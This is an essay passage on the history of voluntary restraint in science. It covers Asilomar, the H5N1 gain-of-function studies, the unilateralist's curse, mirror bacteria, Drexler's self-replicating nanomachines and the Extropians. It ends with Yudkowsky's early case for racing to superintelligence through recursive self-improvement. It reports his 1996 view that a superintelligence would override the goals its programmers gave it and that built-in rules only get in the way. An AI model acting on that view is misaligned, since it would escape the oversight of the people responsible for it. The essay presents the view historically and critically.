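A more lasting criticism concerns who made the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy alone, first by imposing the moratorium and then by lifting it. The historian Luis Campos makes a similar point in Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. He says that technical discussions dominated at Asilomar, that no talks dealt with the people whom the technology would affect, and that participants began writing guidelines only after lawyers had brought up liability. If he is right, fear of lawsuits partly explains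 guidelines that are usually credited to the scientists' conscience.

In their defence, the scientists published their worries before any accident had happened, and they asked a government agency to take over supervision. Compton and Oppenheimer, working in wartime secrecy, did nothing like this in 1942. Outsiders could hardly have raised the alarm, because few knew that such experiments were possible. These points are a good defence of the 1974 letter but a weaker one of Asilomar, where people who wanted to do the experiments decided how much safety was enough.

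### Bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Late in 2011 the public learned that two teams, Ron Fouchier's in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States, had altered the virus so that it spread between mammals. The teams wanted to know which changes in wild viruses to watch for, and to help vaccine makers prepare. Critics feared that the virus would escape, or that somebody would use the published results to start a pandemic. Experiments that give a pathogen new abilities became known as gain-of-function research.

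In December the US government asked *Nature* and *Science* to withhold the details that would let others repeat the work, as Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reported. A month later Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, its promoters partly modeled the pause on the recombinant DNA moratorium. But Berg's committee had acted before anyone did the experiments it worried about, while Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished theirs. Both studies had appeared in full by the end of June.

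The researchers ended the pause after a year, in January 2013, except in countries that had not yet settled the conditions for such work. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in their letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, that "the benefits of this work outweigh the risks" because a virus able to spread between mammals might emerge naturally.

That argument is incomplete. Let n be the yearly chance of a natural flu pandemic, f the fraction of its deaths that the research would prevent, and a the yearly chance that the research causes an equally deadly pandemic through accident or misuse. The research saves more lives than it costs only if

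f × n > a.

The danger in nature raises n but doesn't determine f or a. There were four flu pandemics between 1918 and 2009, so n is roughly 4% a year. If the research would prevent 1% of the deaths in the next pandemic, a has to be below 0.04% a year, or one in 2,500. If the research helps only against H5N1, the limit is lower. Nobody has measured f or a, and disagreements about this research are mostly about those two numbers.

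The US government later took over much of the decision from the researchers. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped funding experiments likely to make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and had a panel review individual proposals instead.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt and implied that such research might have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). Officials had 120 days to produce a new policy but missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

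The policy finally came out in July 2026. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it bans federal funding for research that poses the highest risks to society "without commensurate benefits", including "dangerous gain-of-function" research. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) gives the definition, which covers work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or weakening the effect of a vaccine. Research can therefore meet the definition even if the researchers don't intend any of these outcomes. For projects that merely could lead to one of them, researchers must first weigh the risks against the benefits and plan how to reduce the risks. A single independent board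 will review research for all federal agencies. Projects that NIH suspended in June 2025 stay suspended until the new system is ready.

The American Society for Microbiology has warned that the restrictions could make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. The ban on American funding also does not stop foreign laboratories that have their own money. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that researchers may still design new biological agents on a computer unless they work with certain foreign organizations. In June 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had joined scientists in asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. They warned that AI could weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept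 people from obtaining biological weapons.

### The unilateralist's curse

One willing team would have been enough to make H5N1 more contagious, no matter how many other laboratories had decided against it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that such situations create a "unilateralist's curse". The group with the most optimistic estimate of the work's value decides for everyone, and that estimate is likely to be too optimistic. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner valued the item more than any other bidder did and so may have paid too much.

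Suppose five laboratories are considering the same experiment, and its net value to the world is −10 on some scale. They estimate the value at −25, −18, −10, −4 and +7. The average estimate is correct, and four of the five laboratories would leave the experiment alone. The fifth goes ahead because it sincerely believes the experiment would do good.

This outcome is more likely than not if the laboratories' errors are independent and each follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. A single laboratory then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the experiment to be worthwhile. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 58%. The table compares this with other ways of deciding, and adds a second experiment whose true value is +10.

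| Who decides | Harmful experiment goes ahead | Worthwhile experiment goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, if no others exist | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| The average of five estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | Under 0.1% | 42% |

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone. Laboratories could follow it by pooling their estimates, deferring to a vote or an institution, or becoming less optimistic when they notice that nobody else has acted.

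Conformity has a drawback too. If every laboratory has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, and more often than not the five miss out on a worthwhile experiment. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, defends acting alone, which is the best rule for the worthwhile experiment in the table. The same is probably true of much of science, because a failed experiment usually wastes only time and money, but the balance changes when one mistake could be permanent.

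Voting and averaging help only because the five laboratories make different mistakes. If they all overlook the same thing, they will all be wrong, as happened with mirror life.

### How mirror-life researchers changed their minds

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that it could become possible in 10 to 30 years.

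In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. The participants hoped the bacteria would produce long-lasting drugs and offer clues to the origin of life. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells, told Ornes that everybody there "thought this was cool". The foundation awarded $4 million to one group that year, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), and funders in China and Europe also supported mirror biology.

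If that meeting had held a vote, it would have gone in favour of mirror bacteria. Chemists at Purdue University had warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, but nobody had examined the warning seriously. Glass recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended.

The doubts came from outside the field. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a grant from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy to study biological dangers. In February 2022 he described his fears about mirror life to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman couldn't reassure him, and neither could the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists Relman then consulted. Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group from inside and outside the field tried to refute the hypothesis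 that mirror cells would be an existential threat. The group included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared the 2019 grant.

Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was not worried at first because the immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape. After looking more closely, he realized that the cells that first detect an invader use receptors that are themselves left- or right-handed, so they might never alert the rest of the immune system. Glass told Ornes that he began "feeling ill" as he realized where 20 years of his work might lead.

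In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*. They reported that most of them had at first been sceptical of the risks. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and healthy immune systems clear them. If the immune system failed to detect mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed the host, and the same might be true in other animals and in plants. Outside the body, the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably could not attack mirror bacteria. The scientists could not rule out deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

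Adamala and her 37 colleagues rejected the solution that had worked at Asilomar. Researchers could make mirror bacteria that depend on a nutrient not found in nature, much like the weakened *E. coli* of the 1970s. But the bacteria might evolve out of their dependence, and once a weakened version existed, others could remove the safeguards fairly easily. New antibiotics or resistant crops could protect some people and places, but nobody could spread them through all the world's ecosystems. If containment has to match the risk, on this analysis none is good enough. The group also reversed the burden of proof. The Asilomar scientists let most work continue while they learned more, whereas Adamala and colleagues say nobody should create mirror life unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

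The 38 researchers argued that stopping would sacrifice little, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. This is a much lower estimate of the benefits than the one in 2019, when researchers saw enormous medical potential. The lower estimate seems reasonable, even though people may be tempted to undervalue what they have decided to give up. Most of the medical value lies in the molecules, and the 38 asked for no new restrictions on making them for purposes other than building mirror bacteria.

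### The dissent, and what followed

Some scientists think the warning goes too far. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror life, as a danger to humanity, was "about position 382 on my list". He doubts that anyone will make a mirror organism soon, or that one would be a threat. Others point out that some sugars found on pathogens already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system recognizes both.

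Researchers can test this last objection. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that checking whether the immune system would detect mirror bacteria "shouldn't be hard", and the experiments his centre proposes do not require any step towards making one. The centre's first computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but the evidence on immunity is less certain. Until somebody does those experiments, the estimate of the danger depends on an argument that could be wrong, as the estimate for Trinity did. In this case, though, a mistake would probably mean that the danger was smaller than people feared.

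Hardly anyone argues for creating mirror life, but researchers disagree about how close to it they should get. Adamala would stop before making a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to mirror life would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce drugs more efficiently. He says a mirror organism is far beyond present science. Fady would prefer that nobody made the ribosomes, but could accept them outside cells if no one ever took the next step.

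By early 2026 the warning had changed what funders would support, but it had not produced a binding ban. Participants at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders said they would not pay for research leading to mirror organisms, while Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. In March 2026 scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General called for clear "red lines", according to United Nations University.

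Members of the group behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) note in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. They expect that some people may try to build one because they dismiss the danger, trust their safeguards or imagine they could control mirror life as a weapon.

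### Why stopping was possible

Few groups could have built a mirror bacterium, and several of the people best placed to try signed the warning. The unilateralist's curse is weaker when fewer groups are able to act. In the example above, the chance that at least one laboratory goes ahead with the harmful experiment falls from 58% with five laboratories to 29% with two. In 1974, too, the experts were few enough for one letter in *Science* to reach nearly all of them, and some of the leading ones had written it.

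They also asked for narrow restrictions. Berg's committee named two types of experiment, and Adamala and colleagues want to stop work on one kind of organism and the last components needed to make it. The broader the ban, the more people lose by it and the harder it is to tell who has broken it. Gain-of-function research has been difficult to regulate partly because dangerous experiments are hard to distinguish from ordinary work on viruses. Bill Joy's proposal to give up whole lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics was far broader.

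The biologists also gave up few benefits, because they stopped only a narrow set of experiments. Most recombinant DNA research could resume within a year, and researchers can make mirror molecules for medicine without creating mirror life. The flu researchers went back to work after a year. They believed that their experiments might help prevent a pandemic, so they would have expected a long halt to cost lives.

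The scientists could make their restraint last by persuading funders not to pay for the work. A mirror bacterium would take years of expensive research with no product to sell along the way, so anyone trying to build one would probably depend on a few public agencies and foundations. If these refuse, a researcher who disagrees with the consensus has few other sources of funding. By contrast, people who want to pause AI have to persuade many companies that compete for private investment and expect very large profits.

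Governments also have less reason to race for mirror life than they had for the hydrogen bomb. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States commit to never making mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying, because an organism that spreads through the biosphere would also harm the country that made it. They want to involve China from the start, and warn that working only with allies could provoke competition.

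These conditions may not last. Scientists have given up something they could not yet do, which is easier than giving up something within reach. Each advance in making mirror molecules and synthetic cells will increase the number of people who could try. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the 2024 warning, thinks this has already begun. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes him as saying that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could start from what scientists have already published.

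## Eric Drexler and nanotechnology: promoting a technology while warning of it

The scientists who warned about mirror life asked everyone to stop before anybody could build it. The American engineer Eric Drexler took the opposite position on molecular nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves might destroy life on Earth, yet he urged the democracies to develop them first. He argued that the technology was coming anyway, so responsible people should get there first and use their lead to build defences. Truman had used part of this argument when he approved the hydrogen bomb, but Drexler's book probably contains the first full version.

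### What assemblers were supposed to do

Factories handle atoms in bulk, by melting, cutting and pouring materials. Living cells are more precise. Their ribosomes, machines the size of large molecules, read genetic instructions and link amino acids one at a time to make proteins. Drexler took ribosomes as proof that programmable molecular machines can exist. He expected engineers to design proteins that worked as machine parts, then use them to build tougher machines, which he called assemblers. An assembler would follow instructions on a molecular tape, using a robot arm about a hundred atoms long to press molecules into place.

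A single assembler would take far too long to make anything large, so assemblers would first have to copy themselves. Drexler imagined growing a rocket engine in a vat of them. They would link up into a scaffold in the shape of the engine, build it largely from diamond fibres, and float away. The job would take less than a day, and the engine would weigh less than a tenth as much as a metal one. He also expected molecular machines to enter the body, repair its cells and reverse ageing.

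The ability to copy was also the main danger. Drexler feared artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", which became known as the "gray goo" problem. He also worried that a country that fell even a day behind a rival might be defenceless, and that a dictatorship whose machines did all the work and fighting might "discard most of the population".

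### Doubling every 1,000 seconds

Drexler illustrates the speed of copying with a machine of a billion atoms. If it puts a million atoms in place every second, it finishes a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly how long a bacterium takes. If only the original made copies, it would make 36 in ten hours. But the copies make copies too, so after t seconds the number of machines is

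2^(t/1,000).

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which gives 2^36, or about 68.7 billion.

If they were mostly carbon, those 68.7 billion machines would weigh about a milligram. The next 30 doublings would multiply that by a billion, so the total would pass a ton after about 18 hours and outweigh the Earth after about 38. Drexler adds that the bottle of chemicals would run out long before then. The example shows how fast the machines would multiply if nothing limited them, so the main question is what would limit them. One limit is that machines would wear out, as Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

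Robert Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, had already tried to calculate the other limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He considers a smaller machine that copies itself every 100 seconds. Most rock holds too little energy to power such machines, so he assumes that they eat living things. They might also run short of some elements. The designs of the time needed so much sulphur that searching for it could make copying up to 41 times slower, although engineers might design around this.

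Waste heat is harder to avoid. All living matter weighs about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, and Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machine gives off 100 million joules. Converting all of it into machines would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. If the conversion took two hours, the heat would be more than 350 times the power of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and it would burn the living matter the machines feed on. If it took 20 months, the heat would be about 5% of the power of that sunlight, enough to warm the planet by about 4°C.

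| Limit | Time to consume the biosphere |
|---|---|
| Copying speed only | About 2 hours |
| Drifting on the wind from one place | About a month |
| Waste heat, with 4°C of warming | About 20 months |
| Same warming, with a thousandth of the waste heat | About 14 hours for the last doubling |

Freitas knew of no design efficient enough for the last row. He concluded that satellites could detect the heat in time for people to respond, and that such machines were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident".

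Freitas's own paper describes a less comforting case, in which airborne machines that lived on sunlight and the gases in the air could block out the sun about two days after the first one began copying, if they spread fast enough. The sky would go from a measurable 1% dimming to darkness in only three and a half hours, although sensitive dust monitors might give earlier warning. In an email, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), the programmer Hal Finney thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate full of generalities. In another, Finney doubted that anyone could build a working replicator from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone, the four elements Freitas had assumed.

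So the doubling example greatly exaggerates what gray goo could do, but gray goo could still do harm within Freitas's limits. Those limits give people more time to respond, which helps only if somebody has a defence ready.

### The case for getting there first

Drexler's argument depends on five premises:

1. Assemblers are possible, and competition will lead somebody to build them.
2. No campaign, treaty or war can stop everyone from doing so.
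3. A partial ban is worse than none, because it holds back careful groups and leaves the lead to others.
4. The democracies can stay ahead, and people can trust them with the power this brings.
5. A careful leader will have time to build defences before others can build dangerous replicators.

Drexler wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" of the most dangerous advances, rather than for everyone to go as fast as possible. He opposed a secret crash programme because the Soviet Union might attack before it was finished. Later advocates often gave a shorter version of his argument. Freitas and Merkle argue that attempts to block the research will fail and will mainly slow down responsible groups working on defence.

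### Whether assemblers are possible

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought the first premise was false. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a machine could control a chemical reaction only by holding every atom near the reaction site. The machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky to release some atoms.

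Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes have no such fingers, yet they build molecules reliably. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule against the right spot on another one, and the two would react by ordinary chemistry. In a longer exchange published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but wrote that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his machines would not use enzymes or water. Smalley insisted that pushing two molecules together does not generally produce the desired reaction.

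Drexler was more convincing in the argument about fingers, because ribosomes show that molecular machines can follow a program. Smalley's later objection was stronger, and Drexler could answer it only with calculations. Freitas and Merkle point out that Drexler never said assemblers could build everything. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that little in *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, is likely to be very wrong. But a machine can be consistent with the laws of physics and still be too difficult for anyone to build. In a 2006 review, the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems would work, and called for experiments.

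The other half of the premise, that competition would produce assemblers, looks weaker now than it did in 1986. Drexler expected every small step towards them to bring medical, military or commercial benefits, but most of the profitable steps led elsewhere. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2015), he explained that "nanotechnology" often meant work on materials and very small devices that was largely unrelated to assemblers. Competition drives a technology forward only if the early stages are profitable, and for decades a lack of interest did much to hold back assemblers, which Drexler had thought no ban could stop.

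### Whether a ban would fail

Drexler's best argument against a treaty compares nanotechnology with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs rare materials and large plants, so inspectors know what to look for. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, with no obvious place to stop, and a dangerous replicator would be too small to see. He wrote that only "detailed, universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could stop everyone indefinitely, and he considered such policing about as dangerous as the technology.

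Drexler's claim that a partial ban is worse than none is convincing for nanotechnology as a whole but less so for its most dangerous part. Freitas, who did not want to stop the field, proposed an immediate worldwide moratorium on building machines that forage for themselves and multiply. He would have allowed software simulations and safer kinds of replication. Like the biologists' bans, this one is narrow enough that most researchers would lose little by obeying it. Inspectors would struggle to detect violations, so Drexler is right that the world would still need defences. But the ban would hardly hold back responsible groups, so his claim depends on how much a ban covers.

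### Whether the leader would have time

Drexler wrote during the Cold War, when he could plausibly treat the democracies as the careful side and the Soviet Union as the dangerous one. The Soviet Union collapsed five years later. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which Drexler wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, describes a hypothetical arms race between Japan, Europe and the United States. Although all three were democracies, their strategists in the story are "shaken" by what the technology would let an attacker do.

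Drexler's plan was also in tension with his own prediction. He wanted the leading countries to reassure their rivals, for instance by working openly and offering the Soviet Union a part in the project. But he predicted that the leader would probably "use its strength to ensure that no opponents are allowed to catch up". A government that believed this would have a reason to attack early, or at least to race harder, whatever the leader promised.

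For defence he proposed "active shields", swarms of machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators as white blood cells do germs. He admitted that a replicator would be much easier to design than a shield, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Even a careful leader would therefore go through a dangerous period, and would survive it only if its lead was longer than the time it needed to build the shield. If the shield took five years and rivals were two years behind, the world would be unprotected for three years after the rivals caught up.

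Drexler proposed two ways to close that gap. The leader could keep assemblers in sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that would burn their contents if anyone opened them, and give the public only assemblers that made harmless products. It could also use AI to design the shield, since he thought automated engineers might do a million years' work in one year. Survival would then depend on AI, which he considered about as dangerous as nanotechnology, and some of his readers later hurried towards AI for that reason.

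To clear the air of the sun-blocking machines he describes, Freitas would launch 88,000 tonnes of defensive robots from a million sites. Together they would carry a fine net covering the whole planet. The robots would not copy themselves, so somebody would have to make and store them in advance. A civilization with mature nanotechnology might do this easily, but one that had just built its first assembler could not.

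### Rules for machines nobody could build

Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. In February 1999, the institute held a workshop in Monterey, California, on rules for developers. Drexler and Ralph Merkle took part, and the institute published the resulting guidelines the next year.

Rothblatt, an entrepreneur who later wrote about the guidelines, presents them as a flowchart. The developer first asks whether a machine copies itself. If it doesn't, the work may go ahead as long as it is safe for workers, the public and the environment and does not threaten national security. If it does, the developer must then ask whether the copying happens in a controlled environment. The guidelines ruled out replicators that could multiply in nature. Developers were also supposed to make their machines depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin", or on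 instructions broadcast from outside, and to share the means of building them only with people who had accepted the rules.

The weakened bacteria of the 1970s relied on similar safeguards, which the mirror-life researchers now consider inadequate because bacteria evolve. Drexler thought, reasonably, that engineers could make replicators unable to evolve by designing them to fail when changed at random, as most computer programs do. But he had no good answer to the risk that someone would remove the safeguards on purpose.

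Compliance with the guidelines was voluntary at first. A later version consisted of scorecards that developers could use to assess themselves, and Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, wrote that accepting responsibility for the risks was "not optional". By then, according to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Nanotech R&D Guidelines New Version Released*, the guidelines included a role for governments, companies and other organizations in enforcing controls. Rothblatt did not accept the central rule and proposed giving an international body exclusive rights over self-replicating machines. This body could allow some of them to multiply in the open. Neither plan could be tested, because nobody could yet build such machines.

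### Factories instead of replicators

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, found a better safeguard in the design of the manufacturing system. Their paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* argued that useful manufacturing does not require free-living replicators. A desktop factory could hold its molecular machines in fixed positions and pass parts from one to the next. Like the robots in a car factory, these machines could not escape and live in the wild. The Foresight Institute announced the paper in a press release, *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004).

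Such a factory could still multiply quickly. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix describes one made of many tiny fabricators and argues that it should be able to duplicate itself. If each factory made another every day, one would become more than a billion in 30 days. But the factories could multiply only while people supplied power, materials and instructions. A free-living replicator would be harder to design and more dangerous because it would have to find its own energy and materials and survive outdoors, and a manufacturer would have no reason to want one.

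That mostly answers the fear of an accident, but it does little about war, because someone could use a factory to build weapons, including replicators. Drexler and his co-authors had separated the two problems in 1991. In Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, another chapter of their book, they answer "a clear yes" to whether well-meaning people could use nanotechnology safely, and "an apprehensive maybe" to whether the world could keep the peace.

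By 2004 the public mostly knew about the hypothetical accident called gray goo. *Engines of Creation* gives it only a few paragraphs, but the magazine *Omni* had brought it to a mass audience within months. The future King Charles III later asked the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, to look into the risks of nanotechnology. The society reported in July 2004 that self-replicating machines were too far off to concern regulators. Smalley had accused Drexler of frightening children. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo", because the fear was hindering research that didn't involve replicators.

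### Forty years later

As of 2026 nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that copies itself. Drexler's ideas about protein design, the early part of his route, have held up better. In 1986 some biochemists despaired of designing proteins soon because they could not predict how natural ones fold. Drexler replied that engineers could choose proteins that fold predictably. Researchers can now design proteins and predict how natural ones fold, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for using AI to predict protein structures. Going from designed proteins to machines that build in diamond is a much larger step. The Foresight Institute still discusses active shields, and its *Defend Against Physical Threats* treats new materials made with molecular precision as something that may come soon.

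Drexler's early warning did some good by making the people most interested in molecular manufacturing think about safety before anyone had invested money or a reputation in free-living replicators. The idea of building them was easy to drop at that stage, and would have been much harder to drop once designers had a working product. But nobody can say how much danger the warning averted, because no project came close enough to building a replicator for the guidelines to restrain it.

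Warning so early also had drawbacks. Without a machine to examine, the public remembered the most vivid scenario, which turned out to be one of the easiest to avoid, and gave less attention to the arms race, for which Drexler had no good solution. His plan also required the people who worried about nanotechnology to lead its development, which they never did. Funding and researchers went to other work that was also called nanotechnology, and the advocates of molecular manufacturing remained a small group with little influence over it. Drexler eventually left the institute he had co-founded and, according to EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*, turned to research on the risks of AI. By then, the founders of AI companies were also arguing that people worried about a technology should be the first to develop it.

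## The Extropians: racing to superintelligence, and Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky had been thinking about nanotechnology since he was eleven, and by nineteen he believed that Drexler's active shields would never work. He concluded that somebody had to build a superintelligence before anyone built an assembler, because only a mind far better than a human one could keep the world safe once assemblers existed. He argued this on the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group known for its optimism about technology. In 2000 he helped found an institute to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, but within a year he was working on how to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

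### The group and its list

The philosopher Max More and a friend who called himself T. O. Morrow started the Extropian movement in 1988 with 50 copies of a magazine, *Extropy*, whose name they meant as the opposite of entropy. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who knew several members, describes the group in *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000). The Extropians' principles included perpetual progress, self-transformation and "practical optimism" (called "dynamic optimism" in earlier versions), which meant looking for solutions and acting on them rather than trusting that things would turn out well.

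The principles also opposed "authoritarian social control". Most members were libertarians who wanted little or no government, and some had personal reasons. Sasha Chislenko, a computer scientist who had left the Soviet Union illegally, considered government almost entirely evil. Yudkowsky said his childhood had taught him how much damage loving, well-meaning people can do when they try to run a life they don't understand.

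The email list began in 1991. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* makes one archive searchable. It holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people over roughly eight years. Contributors to the list included Drexler, Robin Hanson, Hal Finney, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who later worked with Bostrom on the unilateralist's curse. They badly wanted the new technologies, and they were also among the first to argue regularly about how those technologies might end the human race.

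Goertzel quotes a 1993 interview in which the roboticist Hans Moravec, a hero of the Extropian movement, said that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Max More's ideal, by contrast, was a powerful being that overflowed with benevolence. Goertzel thought the movement never resolved the contradiction between these two views.

### The case for haste

Yudkowsky took the idea of a "Singularity" from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that people would soon create minds more intelligent than their own, and that the change would be comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. Yudkowsky came across the idea in a library book and immediately decided how he would spend his life.

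In November 1996, aged 17, Yudkowsky published an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. In his announcement to the Extropians' mailing list, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he wrote, "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" His moral argument was that about 150,000 people die every day and a superintelligence could prevent those deaths, so each day of delay means another 150,000 people die.

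He also thought the wait could be short. Ten days later, in *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), an email to someone *Fortune* had interviewed on the subject, he set out a timetable. Computing power doubles every 18 months. Once computers can do the research themselves, the first doubling still takes 18 months, but then they run twice as fast, so the second takes nine months and the third takes four and a half:

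18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months.

In theory, computing power becomes infinite three years after computers match the human brain. He put the brain at 10^17 operations a second and the computers of 1996 at 10^12. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings, or 25 years, and adding the last three years gives a date close to the one he chose, 2025. In the same email he called the argument "totally implausible". Like Drexler's calculation for replicators that double every 1,000 seconds, it ignores everything that might run out. But he also thought it was too pessimistic, because computers, unlike bacteria, would be able to think.

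That left the possibility that the superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky was sure that "the Powers", as he called such minds, would be ethical. In December 1996 he argued that people pursue most of their goals for the sake of other goals, as when somebody crosses a room to fetch a tissue and wants the tissue to stop an itch. A sufficiently intelligent mind would question every link in this chain, override goals that evolution or a programmer had put there, and look for one that justified itself. He thought such a goal would be the same for every mind, so a superintelligence would find out what was truly right and do it. Built-in rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics could only get in the way. The Powers would know whether human life had an objective meaning, and if it had none, Yudkowsky didn't care "if we get ground up for spare atoms."

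Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, replied to that last remark, "I care." He also asked how Yudkowsky could assume that a mind that found the ultimate goal would be ethical, when Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know what the goal was. Yudkowsky came to ask the same question several years later.

### How fast would it happen?

In 1998 Hanson tried to get people to examine Vinge's idea more carefully. He invited 34 people to write comments for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. The argument then moved to the Extropian list for two weeks in September.

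Much of it was about how fast an AI could improve. Speed matters for safety because people can correct mistakes in an AI that improves gradually, but perhaps not in one that goes from human level to far beyond it in a few days.

Hanson doubted the explosive version because far more people were designing computer hardware than 50 years earlier, yet hardware did not double correspondingly faster. Adding artificial researchers might not speed up progress much either. Max More was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that a superintelligence would follow immediately.

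Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called More's doubt the best objection anyone had raised. His answer rested on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. He wanted to write a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, and everything would then depend on how large the next one was. In simplified form, suppose that the first improvement is worth one unit and every later one is r times the one before. If r is below 1, the improvements add up to

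1 / (1 − r).

With r at 0.5, the AI gains two units in total and stalls. With r at 0.9, it stalls after gaining ten. With r at 1.1, its gains have no limit and total more than 1,000 units after 50 rounds. Yudkowsky expected r to rise above 1 once the AI understood its own design, which he thought would happen before it reached human level. He admitted that More might be right, since nearly all humans have about the same intelligence and minds may get stuck at that level. But he thought a stalled AI would break through within ten years.

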